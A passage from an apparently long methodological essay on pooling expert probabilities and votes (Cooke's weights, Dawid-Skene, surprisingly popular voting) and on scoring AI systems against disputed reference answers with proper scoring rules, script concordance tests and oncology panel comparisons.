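Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which the analyst sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the pool on the others. Clemen used such a test in 2008 to argue that performance weights had no clear advantage, but his sample of studies was small. Cooke's *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013) discusses several later attempts on his database. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, in *Resources*, presents cross-validated results for 62 studies as clear evidence in favor of performance weights. But the score still combines calibration with information, so cross-validation answers only the second of the two objections.

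Calleo summarises two other criticisms. One is that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts might score better by reporting something other than what they believe. The other is that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

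Calleo's simulations help because they use a proper scoring rule to score forecasts of new questions. Each simulated panel had eight experts and 20 seed questions. When every expert kept a weight proportional to calibration times information, the pool's errors were 13% to 19% smaller than with equal weights. Under the usual procedure, which optimises the cutoff, one or two experts got almost all the weight, and the pool did little or no better than with equal weights. Simulated experts may not behave like real ones, but the results suggest that an organiser should use the weights without optimising the cutoff.

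### When the seed questions are too similar

The calibration score treats every seed question as a separate test. If eight questions ask about terrorist attacks in eight regions in 2016, one worldwide surge could make an expert wrong on all of them, and the score would count that surprise eight times. In Calleo's most extreme simulations, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on the standard score, when only 5% should have.

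Calleo then examined three real studies on political violence, conflict, and oil and economic growth. Their 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, or about 8 to 15 under other reasonable assumptions. If surprises on any two questions correlate at 0.25 or more, even an unlimited number of questions of the same type would carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

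Similarity between seed questions also affects the experts' weights. Calleo recalculated the 45 published studies as if their seed questions carried only half as much information as they appeared to. More than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 44% of the studies, and a different expert received the highest weight in 9%. Even with this adjustment, just over half of all the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so similar questions can't explain all the poor calibration.

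Correcting for the similarity is fairer to the experts, but it didn't improve the simulated forecasts. For example, in a panel where half the experts were badly calibrated and the seed questions were strongly related, the errors were 86% as large as those with equal weights after the correction, compared with 83% before it. The uncorrected score penalised every expert too much, but it penalised the worst experts most, and they deserved little weight anyway. The organiser should choose seed questions from different years, places and topics to avoid the similarity in the first place.

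### Performance weights for probabilities

Cooke's procedure needs ranges for quantities. For yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, use a simpler version. They take each expert's average logarithmic score on the seed questions, $S_i$, and set

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\tau S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau S_j}},$$

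where a larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the best experts. Their setting of $\tau = 1$ is gentle. Suppose economists A and B average −1.0 on the seed questions, C averages −0.6, and D and E average −0.5. (Always answering 0.5 would score −0.69.) The weights move the linear pool only from 0.56 to 0.50.

Zheng and Zhang's experts were language models answering two multiple-choice tests, with a fifth of the questions as seeds. These are the accuracies on the harder test, MMLU-Pro:

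| Method | Three strong models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| One weight per model | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| One weight per model and subject | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Performance weights made little difference when the models were about equally good. In the mixed panel, they recovered the roughly four points lost by including weaker models, but the weighted pool did no better than the best single model. It did make fewer confident mistakes, giving a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model.

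A panel of human experts rarely answers hundreds of seed questions, so the experts' weights will be much less certain. Weighting is worthwhile mainly when the organiser expects the experts to differ widely in skill. Otherwise, equal weights are simpler and almost as good.

### Estimating accuracy from votes alone

Many panels give only votes. If the organiser knows how accurate each expert is, turning the votes into a probability is straightforward. Suppose three raters who are each right 60% of the time say yes, and one who is right 90% of the time says no. If their errors are independent and the odds were even to begin with, the odds of yes are

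$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{3} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.375.$$

So the probability of "no" is 0.73, although three out of four raters said yes.

Usually nobody knows how accurate each rater is. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate this from the votes alone, provided the same raters have answered many questions. Their model gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table showing, for each possible true answer, how often the rater gives each reply. The table for a radiologist who reports pneumonia too readily has many "yes" replies for healthy patients, so their "no" counts for more than their "yes".

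The estimation works in a loop:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as the provisional truth.
2. Fill in each rater's table by comparing their replies with the provisional answers.
3. Use the tables to calculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
4. Fill in the tables again, counting each question according to those probabilities. A question that is 73% likely to be a "no" counts as 0.73 of a "no" and 0.27 of a "yes".
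5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, let $\mu_c$ be the overall share of questions whose answer is $c$, and let $\pi_r(c, y)$ be the chance that rater $r$ replies $y$ when the answer is $c$. If rater $r$ replied $y_{ir}$ to question $i$, the probability that its answer is $c$ is

$$\gamma_{ic} = \frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r(c, y_{ir})}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r(c', y_{ir})}.$$

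The example with four raters is this formula with known accuracies and $\mu = 0.5$ for both answers.

Multiplying the raters' chances together assumes that their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose two of three raters trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. The third works independently and is right 90% of the time. The pair always form the majority, so the first round estimates their accuracy at 100%. The third rater agrees with them on 66% of questions, so that rater's estimated accuracy is 66%. The next round changes nothing, and the loop ends with these estimates, even though the third rater is the most accurate.

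The same thing happens on a larger scale when most of a field shares a mistake. The loop treats the experts who make the mistake as accurate and the dissenters as unreliable, so it can give the wrong answer a probability close to 1, whereas a plain vote share would at least record the dissent. No one can detect the problem from the votes alone. On yes-or-no questions, the votes fit equally well with the opposite explanation, in which every "accurate" rater is nearly always wrong. Only the starting assumption that majorities tend to be right rules out that explanation.

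Seed questions with known answers provide an outside check on the estimates. They work best if they are as difficult as the disputed questions, since experts who all do well on easy questions may still share a mistake on hard ones.

### Keeping the probabilities: STABLEVAL

After running the loop, an organiser might keep only the most probable answer to each question. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, keep the probabilities. Their raters judge AI systems' replies as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and each reply earns its expected credit:

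$$\text{credit}(i) = \sum_c \gamma_{ic}\,v(c),$$

where $v$ might be 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three levels. If a reply has a 73% chance of being correct and a 27% chance of being incorrect, it gets 0.73.

Bonagiri and colleagues mainly wanted rankings of systems that stay the same when the set of raters changes. The results depend on how much data there is:

- In MT-Bench, 65 people had judged 960 responses from six models, and they were unanimous on only 17%. When the researchers drew random subsets of the raters, a model's rank varied with a standard deviation of 0.20 under expected credit and 0.26 under majority voting. With all the raters, both methods put the six models in the same order.
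- In two other datasets, each comparing two systems, every method gave perfectly stable rankings.
- In a set of medical summaries with 39 responses and two raters, expected credit was less stable than majority voting, with a standard deviation of 0.59 against 0.50.

The simulations, where the correct scores are known, are less favourable to expected credit than the stability results. When 40% of the raters were adversarial, the mean squared error of the systems' scores was 0.0084 with majority voting, 0.0055 with expected credit and 0.0035 with the most probable answers from the Dawid-Skene model. Bonagiri and colleagues report a higher error for expected credit than for majority voting when each item has only three labels (0.0057 against 0.0048), although they say that expected credit consistently has the lower error of the two.

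Expected credit still has an advantage for disputed questions because it preserves how uncertain each answer is. But it depends on the same independence assumption as the original model, and Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when raters share biases. A ranking may then be stable across subsets of raters because the raters in each one make the same mistake.

### Asking experts to predict the vote

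Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a method that can overrule the majority on a single question without any record of past performance. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The method selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% vote yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know about Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, because they realise the mistake is common. If the average prediction is 75% yes, "yes" is less popular than predicted, so the rule selects "no".

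To see why this works, suppose everybody knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Anyone who is unsure predicts something in between, so the average prediction is above 60% and below 90%. If 60% actually vote yes, that is lower than the average prediction, which can only happen if the answer is no. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) gives the general version for two answers and notes that the original rule assumes people don't answer strategically. An expert who wanted "yes" to win could vote yes and predict a low share for it.

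Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across these topics it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. All of these questions had answers that could be looked up, and on some of them a minority knew the answer.

The rule is less well suited to disputed questions. It works when some people have information that they know others lack. If the organiser has already given every expert the same evidence, as in the migraine example, little of that advantage may remain. The rule can also favour a fringe school. If 8% of researchers support a discredited theory but the field expects, on average, that only 3% do, the theory is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

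The rule also needs a large group. If 60% of the five economists vote yes and they predict, on average, that 65% will, the rule selects "no", even though a five-point gap is not meaningful with so few voters.

Questions with more than two possible answers require more information. According to *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021), the 2017 rule could identify the truth for two possible answers and in some special cases, and Prelec and McCoy later extended the approach to any number of answers. For a disputed factual question, it seems best to use the rule as a warning. If the minority's answer is surprisingly popular by a wide margin in a large panel, the organiser should ask the minority what they know before writing the reference answer.

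### What the counts alone can rule out

All the methods for combining votes described so far make assumptions about how the experts behave. Some limits on the experts' accuracy need no such assumptions. For example, Section 1 showed that two experts who disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions can't have an average accuracy above 90%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* shows that an organiser can derive such limits even without knowing which questions the experts disagreed on.

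Its main example has two graders who compared 25 pairs of AI responses, choosing A, B or a tie each time. One grader was the combined vote of the people who created the test, and the other was GPT-4:

| Grader | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Whatever the correct answers are, at least one grader was right on no more than two thirds of the true A's, the true B's or the true ties. Suppose both graders had been right on more than two thirds of each. GPT-4 chose A only four times, so there could be at most five true A's. It chose a tie only three times, so there could be at most four true ties. The creators chose B ten times, so there could be at most 14 true B's. Those limits add up to 23, but there were 25 pairs.

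The paper puts this limit at 46%, but its published counts don't support that figure. If the true answers were six A's, 15 B's and four ties, both graders could have been right on at least two thirds of the items in every category. The method is sound, but it justifies a weaker alarm here than the paper claims.

Limits like this can show that a panel falls short of a required standard, but not which expert is responsible. If the experts agree on everything, the counts rule nothing out, because the experts could all be right or all be wrong. The calculation is quick enough to run on any answer key built from votes, but it can't supply the reference answers.

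### Choosing a method

| What the organiser has | Method to start with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one question and no track record | Logarithmic pool with equal weights | One extreme answer dominates |
| Probabilities, plus many earlier questions with known answers | Logarithmic pool, with a factor fitted to those questions | The earlier questions were easier |
| Ranges for quantities, plus at least ten varied seed questions | Cooke's weights without an optimised cutoff | The seed questions share one surprise |
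| Votes by the same experts on many questions | Dawid-Skene, keeping the probabilities | Most experts share a mistake |
| Votes and predictions from a large group on a yes-or-no question | Vote share, with the surprisingly popular answer as a warning | A fringe view wins |
| Votes from a few experts on one question | Vote counts, with no probability | Readers take the vote share for a probability |

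For the last row, it is usually better to go back and ask for probabilities than to look for a cleverer formula.

The organiser should report more than one result when reasonable methods disagree by enough to matter. For the five economists, the results are:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes |
| Linear pool | 0.56 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.59 |
| Logarithmic pool, factor of 2 | 0.67 |
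| Logarithmic pool, fully independent errors | 0.85 |

All of these figures lean towards yes, so a reader who only wants to know the panel's direction doesn't need the whole list. But 0.59 and 0.85 are very different answers for a reader who needs the probability, and they differ only because they assume different amounts of overlap in the economists' evidence. If the economists have read the same studies and discussed them, 0.59 is a sensible main figure. The organiser could publish 0.67 beside it to show the effect of assuming that some of their evidence was separate.

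Evaluators should choose the main method before any AI system takes the test, because the choice of pool can affect which system scores best.

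## Scoring an answer against an uncertain reference

An AI system gives a probability of 0.7 that the rise in the minimum wage cut teenage employment by more than 1%. The reference answer is also a probability, not a plain "yes", so the organiser needs a rule for turning the two numbers into a score. The rule should not reward exaggeration. The examples below use a reference of 0.56, the linear pool of the five economists' probabilities. They also assume that the system states its probability as a number, since interpreting words like "probably" is a separate problem.

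### Rules that favour honest probabilities

It is easiest to start with a question whose answer is known. Let $x$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let $q$ be the probability that the system gave to "yes". The *Brier score* is the squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = (q - x)^2.$$

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability that the system gave to "yes" and the truth, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. An answer of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the truth is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Some versions add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure. The *logarithmic score*, also used in the comparison of pools, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct answer, so zero is perfect. An answer of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the truth is yes and −1.20 if it is no.

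Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. Take a forecaster who believes "yes" has probability $p$ but reports $q$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster can't change $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is smallest when $q = p$, so honesty is the best policy. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope is

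$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is positive when $q$ is below $p$ and negative when $q$ is above it, so the peak is again at $q = p$.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the organiser used the absolute error $|q - x|$ instead of its square, the expected error would be $p + (1-2p)q$. This falls as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so anyone who leans even slightly towards yes would do best by answering 1. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.56 expects an error of 0.49 from answering honestly and 0.44 from answering 1.

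### Using a pooled probability as the reference

The organiser can't look up $x$ for a disputed question. What the organiser can do is treat the reference as the probability of "yes" and calculate the expected score, which for the Brier score is the formula just derived. The results for five possible answers are:

| System's answer | Expected Brier score, reference 0.56 | Brier score, majority key "yes" | Expected logarithmic score, reference 0.56 |
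|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.56 | 0.246 | 0.194 | −0.686 |
| 0.7 | 0.266 | 0.090 | −0.729 |
| 0.9 | 0.362 | 0.010 | −1.072 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0 | −∞ |

With the pooled reference, the penalty is 0.246 for answering 0.56 and 0.44 for answering 1. With the majority key, the penalties for the same answers are 0.194 and 0, so a system loses marks for matching the panel's uncertainty and gets a perfect score for answering with certainty.

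The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule when the organiser uses a majority key, but it now scores predictions of whether most of the panel will say yes. The system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that they will. If it is sure that three of the five economists lean towards yes, it should answer 1, regardless of the evidence on wages.

The term $p(1-p)$, here 0.246, is the same for every system. It can't affect the ranking, but it makes the raw scores hard to interpret. On settled questions, a Brier score of 0.25 is poor, because anyone can get it by always answering 0.5. On this question it is almost the best possible. The organiser should therefore subtract $p(1-p)$ and report the remaining $(q-p)^2$, which is zero for a system that matches the reference exactly. The equivalent for the logarithmic score is

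$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

After the subtraction, a system that always answers 0.5 loses only 0.0036 on this question, while one that answers 1 loses 0.194. Questions with references near 0.5 are good for detecting overconfidence, but they barely distinguish a well-informed system from one that always hedges. When the reference is 0.9, a system that always answers 0.5 loses 0.16. A test needs some questions like this to measure knowledge as well as caution.

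The two rules differ most in how they treat certainty. If a system answers 1 when the reference is below 1, its expected logarithmic score is infinitely bad, and so is its average, even over a thousand questions. Organisers who use the logarithmic score therefore have to keep systems' answers away from 0 and 1, as they do with experts' answers in a logarithmic pool, and the limits they choose affect the results. The Brier score can't exceed 1, which makes it the safer default when the reference may be wrong.

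### How the choice of pool can decide the winner

Suppose one system answers 0.5 and another answers 0.7. Their squared distances from two possible references are:

| Reference | System that answers 0.5 | System that answers 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (linear pool) | 0.0036 | 0.0196 |
| 0.67 (logarithmic pool, factor of 2) | 0.0289 | 0.0009 |

The first system wins with the linear pool and loses with the extremized one, even though the economists' answers are the same in both rows.

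Under the Brier score, the answer closer to the reference always scores better, so the two answers tie when the reference is halfway between them, at 0.60. Under the logarithmic score, they tie at 0.603. The plain logarithmic pool gives a reference of 0.59, just below both points, so the lower answer scores better.

Such effects may cancel out over a long test when the pools differ haphazardly from one question to the next. But extremizing usually pushes every reference away from 0.5, so it tends to favour bolder systems throughout the test. If all 100 questions were like this one, the cautious system would win all 100 with the linear pool and lose all 100 with the extremized pool.

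The organiser can check for this cheaply. If two systems answer $q_1$ and $q_2$, the difference between their expected Brier scores is

$$(q_1 - p)^2 - (q_2 - p)^2 = (q_1 - q_2)(q_1 + q_2 - 2p).$$

This is linear in $p$, so the organiser only needs to recalculate the average with each question's lowest and highest reasonable references. For the strictest check, the organiser can use whichever of the two is worse for the leading system on each question. If that system still leads, its lead doesn't depend on the choice of pool. Otherwise, the organiser should report that the ranking depends on the pool and show both results.

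### What the score means when the reference is wrong

An expected score is a prediction of how a system would do, on average, if the true answers became known. The prediction is reliable only if the reference is well calibrated.

If a panel is overconfident, statements with a reference of 0.8 might turn out true only 60% of the time. When the organiser treats the reference as the true probability, a system that answers 0.8 on these statements has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and one that answers 0.6 has an expected score of 0.20. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident system appears to be ahead. When the answers are scored against what actually turned out to be true, the two systems average 0.28 and 0.24, so the system that answered 0.6 is better.

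If statements with reference $p$ turn out true with frequency $t$, the calculated score differs from the real one by

$$(p - t)(1 - 2q).$$

The error is zero for a system that answers 0.5, and for a given $p$ and $t$ it grows as the answer moves towards 0 or 1. A miscalibrated reference therefore distorts the scores of confident systems most, and it can make those scores better or worse than they should be.

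Even a perfectly calibrated reference can mislead if the system knows more than the panel. Suppose 100 questions each have a reference of 0.56, and the answer to exactly 56 of them is yes. A very good system answers 0.9 on those 56 and 0.1 on the other 44. Its Brier score is 0.01 against the truth but averages 0.40 against the reference, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. This happens because the organiser scores every question using the same 0.56, since the panel couldn't tell which ones had the answer yes.

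The score $(q-p)^2$ measures how far a system's answer is from the panel's pooled opinion, and the organiser should describe it that way. As with a majority key, a system scores best by reproducing the panel's answers. The score is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy when the panel has done well on seed questions and the system is unlikely to know anything the panel doesn't, but the second condition gets harder to defend as systems improve.

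### Giving credit for panel votes

Many panels supply votes instead of probabilities. Medical schools have a well-established way of giving partial credit in such cases, the *script concordance test*, which examines how people revise a judgment when they learn something new. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A 63-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department with weakness on her left side. The examinee is considering a stroke, then learns that the patient uses an oestrogen cream every day. The examinee rates the effect of this information on a scale from −2 (a stroke is ruled out or almost ruled out) to +2 (it is certain or almost certain), with 0 meaning that a stroke is no more or less likely than before.

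A panel of doctors answers the same questions separately. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe the usual scoring:

$$\text{credit for an option} = \frac{\text{votes for that option}}{\text{votes for the most popular option}}.$$

If ten panel members split 5, 4 and 1 over three of five options, those three earn 1, 0.8 and 0.2 points, and the other two earn nothing. The examinee's total score is the average across questions, as a percentage.

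Fournier and colleagues report that some disagreement among panel members is useful in script concordance tests, because questions on which the panel varies are better at separating experienced examinees from inexperienced ones. Writers of ordinary multiple-choice tests treat such questions as bad. Very large disagreements only add noise. For high-stakes exams, Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 panel members and say that going beyond 20 brings little improvement. They acknowledge that researchers still debate how best to score the answers.

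Vote credit is kinder to competent experts than a single-answer key. On the question that split 5, 4 and 1, an expert whose opinions follow the same distribution as the panel's would expect

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.84,$$

compared with 0.5 if only the top answer counted. But guessing also pays better. Choosing at random among the five options earns 0.4 on average, up from 0.2.

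Vote credit has the same fault as the majority key: examinees do best by choosing the option they expect to be most popular with the panel, even if they are convinced the panel is wrong. Letting them divide their answer among options wouldn't help, because an examinee who matched the panel's proportions exactly would get 0.84, while one who put everything on the panel's top option would get 1.

If the aim is to test whether a system knows how opinion is divided, the organiser can use the version of the Brier score for several options. Let $v_k$ be the vote share of option $k$ and $q_k$ the share that the system gives it. The squared distance is

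$$\sum_k (q_k - v_k)^2.$$

For the same question, the two methods give:

| System's answer | Vote credit (higher is better) | Squared distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on the top option | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 50%, 40% and 10% | 0.84 | 0 |
| One third on each of the three | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The squared distance puts the accurate description of the panel first and the overconfident answer last. It still measures only knowledge of expert opinion.

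### Always choosing the middle answer

A scoring method based on votes can also reward someone who ignores the questions. Lineberry and colleagues showed in 2013 that on one script concordance test, a person who answered 0 every time would have outscored most of the real examinees. That test had a panel of only eight, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the calculation on three published tests with panels of 16 to 42 doctors:

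| Test | Always answering 0 | Random guessing | Students' average | Residents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 52.2 | 35.8 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| Neurology | 53.2 | 35.9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| General surgery | 51.7 | 42.6 | none took it | 68.1 |

Always answering 0 beat random guessing on all three tests, by more than 15 points on two of them. On the radiation-oncology test, it also did slightly better than the average of 70 medical students. Only eight students took the neurology test, so their average is less reliable.

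The strategy works because 0 is rarely a very bad answer. It was the panel's top choice on about 24% of the radiation-oncology questions, which accounts for 24 of the 52 points. The other 28 came from partial credit on questions where some panel members chose 0 but more chose something else.

Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees used the trick. Between 21% and 31% of all answers were 0, with little difference between students and doctors. They propose limiting questions whose top panel answer is 0 to fewer than 10% of the test. They tried this on the radiation-oncology data, removing such questions one at a time. When only six of these 22 questions remained, always answering 0 scored more than two standard deviations below the average examinee, which would fail under a common pass mark.

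The remedy removes most of the questions that measure whether a doctor can recognise irrelevant information, which is one purpose of the test. It also leaves fewer questions to cover the subject, and Lubarsky and colleagues tried it on only one test. For an AI evaluation, it seems better to keep the questions and publish the score for always answering 0 next to the systems' scores. The organiser has a record of every answer and can easily see whether a system relies on the middle of the scale.

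### Language models on script concordance tests

Liam McCoy and colleagues used this format to test language models in a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. They assembled 750 questions from ten collections spanning several countries and medical specialties. According to *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, nine of the ten collections had not been released before, so the models had little opportunity to memorise them. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors).

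PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the published scores for five of the ten models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models optimised for reasoning matched or beat the students on several of the tests but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They also chose the extremes of the scale too often, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

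In an interview reported in The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, McCoy described a more specific weakness. About 30% of the questions contained irrelevant information that should not have changed the diagnosis, and the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. This is the opposite of always answering 0, and it must have lost them a lot of credit. The lowest score in the table, 52.1%, is close to what the always-0 strategy earned on Lubarsky and colleagues' three tests. Those tests used different questions, so an organiser would need to score the strategy on the same 750 questions to know whether it would have matched Gemini.

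The overuse of extreme answers is harder to interpret. A model that answers +2 where the whole panel answered +1 agrees about the direction and may just use the scale differently, but it gets zero vote credit, the same as if it had answered −2. The organiser could check for this by merging the scale into "less likely", "no change" and "more likely", although random guessing then scores between 44 and 54 on Lubarsky and colleagues' tests. Different use of the scale can't explain the finding about irrelevant information, because a model that treats a detail as significant has to choose a direction.

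The panel can also be wrong about what is irrelevant. For some findings, researchers have measured how much more often each one occurs in patients with a disease than in patients without it, and this ratio shows how far a doctor's opinion should shift. Lubarsky and colleagues list a 2014 study that compared emergency consultants' judgments with such ratios among the evidence that casts doubt on these tests.

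All the models in the table came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on a collection of medical tests that includes the same 750 questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the combined results of the 19 tests that didn't need a model as judge. The combined ranking doesn't show whether newer models still overreact to irrelevant details.

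### Agreement with a panel of cancer specialists

The St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference meets every two years, and its panel votes on treatments for which the evidence is weak or conflicting. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026), in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, compared AI models' answers with the panel's votes at the 2025 meeting. They selected 81 multiple-choice questions, each with votes from 61 to 69 experts. In late August and early September 2025, they asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each question once and told them to use only evidence published by the end of February, before the conference.

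The models chose the panel's most popular option on 54% to 64% of the questions. On the 66 questions with at least three options, they chose one of the two most popular on 77% to 89%. To interpret the first result, Oseledchyk and colleagues calculated how often random guessing would have matched the panel:

| Number of options | Questions | Models matched the top choice | Expected from guessing |
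|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 14 | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 35 | 60.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 or more | 17 | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| All | 81 | 58.6% | 29.8% |

(The published percentages imply the numbers of questions with three, four, and five or more options.) The models scored 65% on two-option questions, only 15 points better than guessing. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from −5 to 33 points, so the models may have done no better than chance. They scored lowest on the questions with the most options, but beat guessing by 24 points on them.

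The top-two result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would succeed on about half of those questions. Top-two scoring also gives the two most popular options equal credit, however the votes fell. If 60 experts choose one option, three choose another and two choose a third, a model that picks the option with three votes gets full marks, whereas vote credit would give the model 0.05.

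To compare questions with different numbers of options, Oseledchyk and colleagues defined the strength of the panel's consensus as

$$\frac{P_{\max} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k} \times 100,$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the vote share of the top option and $k$ is the number of options. If 60% of the experts choose the top option, the strength is 20 when there are two options and 47 when there are four. In their statistical model, each extra point multiplied the odds of a match by 1.04, so ten points multiplied them by about 1.5. The models matched the panel less than half the time where consensus was weak and 75% to 100% of the time where it was nearly unanimous.

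Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the models mainly amplify the prevailing evidence and give scattered answers when the evidence is contested. However, any competent answerer would show some of this pattern, because even experts match a panel's top choice less often when the panel is divided, as the chest X-ray test showed.

The average vote share of the top option is a more demanding baseline than guessing, because it is how often an individual panel member agrees with the panel. Pan, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, report an average of 62% across 139 questions from the same conference. With two sets of treatment guidelines to consult, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and ChatGPT-4o matched the top choice on 60% to 63% of the questions, about as often as the panel's own members did. This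 doesn't show that the models are as good as the members, because when they disagree with the panel, their answers could be worse than a dissenting member's.

Pan and colleagues also asked each model every question at least five times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the experts' votes. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 109 questions, whereas at least 80% of the experts agreed on only 25. But the variation between runs needn't match the probabilities the model would state if asked. To test whether a model can estimate how experts are divided, an organiser should ask it for percentages and compare those with the votes.

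A count of matches also can't distinguish a bad answer from a defensible one. Oseledchyk, a breast-cancer oncologist, therefore reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two of the four models had matched the panel, and sorted them into three groups:

| Judgment of the models' answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| Worse reasoning or missing knowledge | 18 |
| A defensible alternative | 14 |
| A good point that the panel had given too little weight | 8 |

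Thirteen of the 18 questions in the top row concerned drug treatment for hormone-sensitive cancers. In seven scenarios, none of the models mentioned NATALEE, a major trial of one such treatment, although one model applied its results correctly elsewhere. In two of the eight questions in the bottom row, models preferred hormone therapy to chemotherapy before surgery for a type of tumour where trials gave some support to that choice.

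By this classification, the models' answers were at least defensible on 22 of the 40 questions, yet a key containing only the panel's top choice would score all 40 the same. The classification is uncertain, because one person made it while knowing which answers came from the panel. Oseledchyk and colleagues point out that adding reviewers would not remove that bias. Many of the questions also ask what doctors should recommend, which is partly a matter of values. A fairer review would give the competing answers and their reasons to oncologists who have not seen the votes, without telling them which answer was the panel's.

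## Judging written answers about disputed facts

People usually ask an AI system questions like "Did the higher minimum wage put teenagers out of work?" rather than asking for a probability, and they get a few paragraphs back. A grader can't score those paragraphs by subtracting a reference probability such as 0.56, so the organiser has to decide what a good answer contains and have someone check for it. A grader can check whether the answer reports the main positions, gives each the weight that the evidence supports, conveys the right confidence in its wording, and makes true supporting claims.

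### A rubric for the minimum-wage question

A *rubric* is a list of criteria with marks for each. Suppose the economists' folder on State X contains two studies. One compares State X with its neighbour and finds teenage employment 2% lower after the rise. The other compares it with a group of similar states and finds no clear difference. The pooled probability that the rise cut teenage employment by more than 1% is still 0.56. A short rubric could be:

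| Criterion | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Both, with the main evidence for each | Both without evidence, or one with it | Anything less |
| Weight | Treats the two as about equally well supported | Clearly favours one | Dismisses one |
| Confidence | Conveys a probability of 0.41 to 0.71 | Conveys 0.26 to 0.40 or 0.72 to 0.86 | Anything else, or no estimate |
| Claims | At least two specific claims, all true | One true claim, or a mixture of true and false | No true specific claims |

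Here is a one-sided answer:

*Yes. The higher minimum wage clearly cost teenagers jobs. A comparison with the neighbouring state puts the fall in teenage employment at 2%, and no serious study finds otherwise.*

And here is a vague one:

*Economists disagree about this. Some believe that a higher minimum wage costs jobs, and others believe that it doesn't. There are good arguments on both sides, and the effect depends on many factors.*

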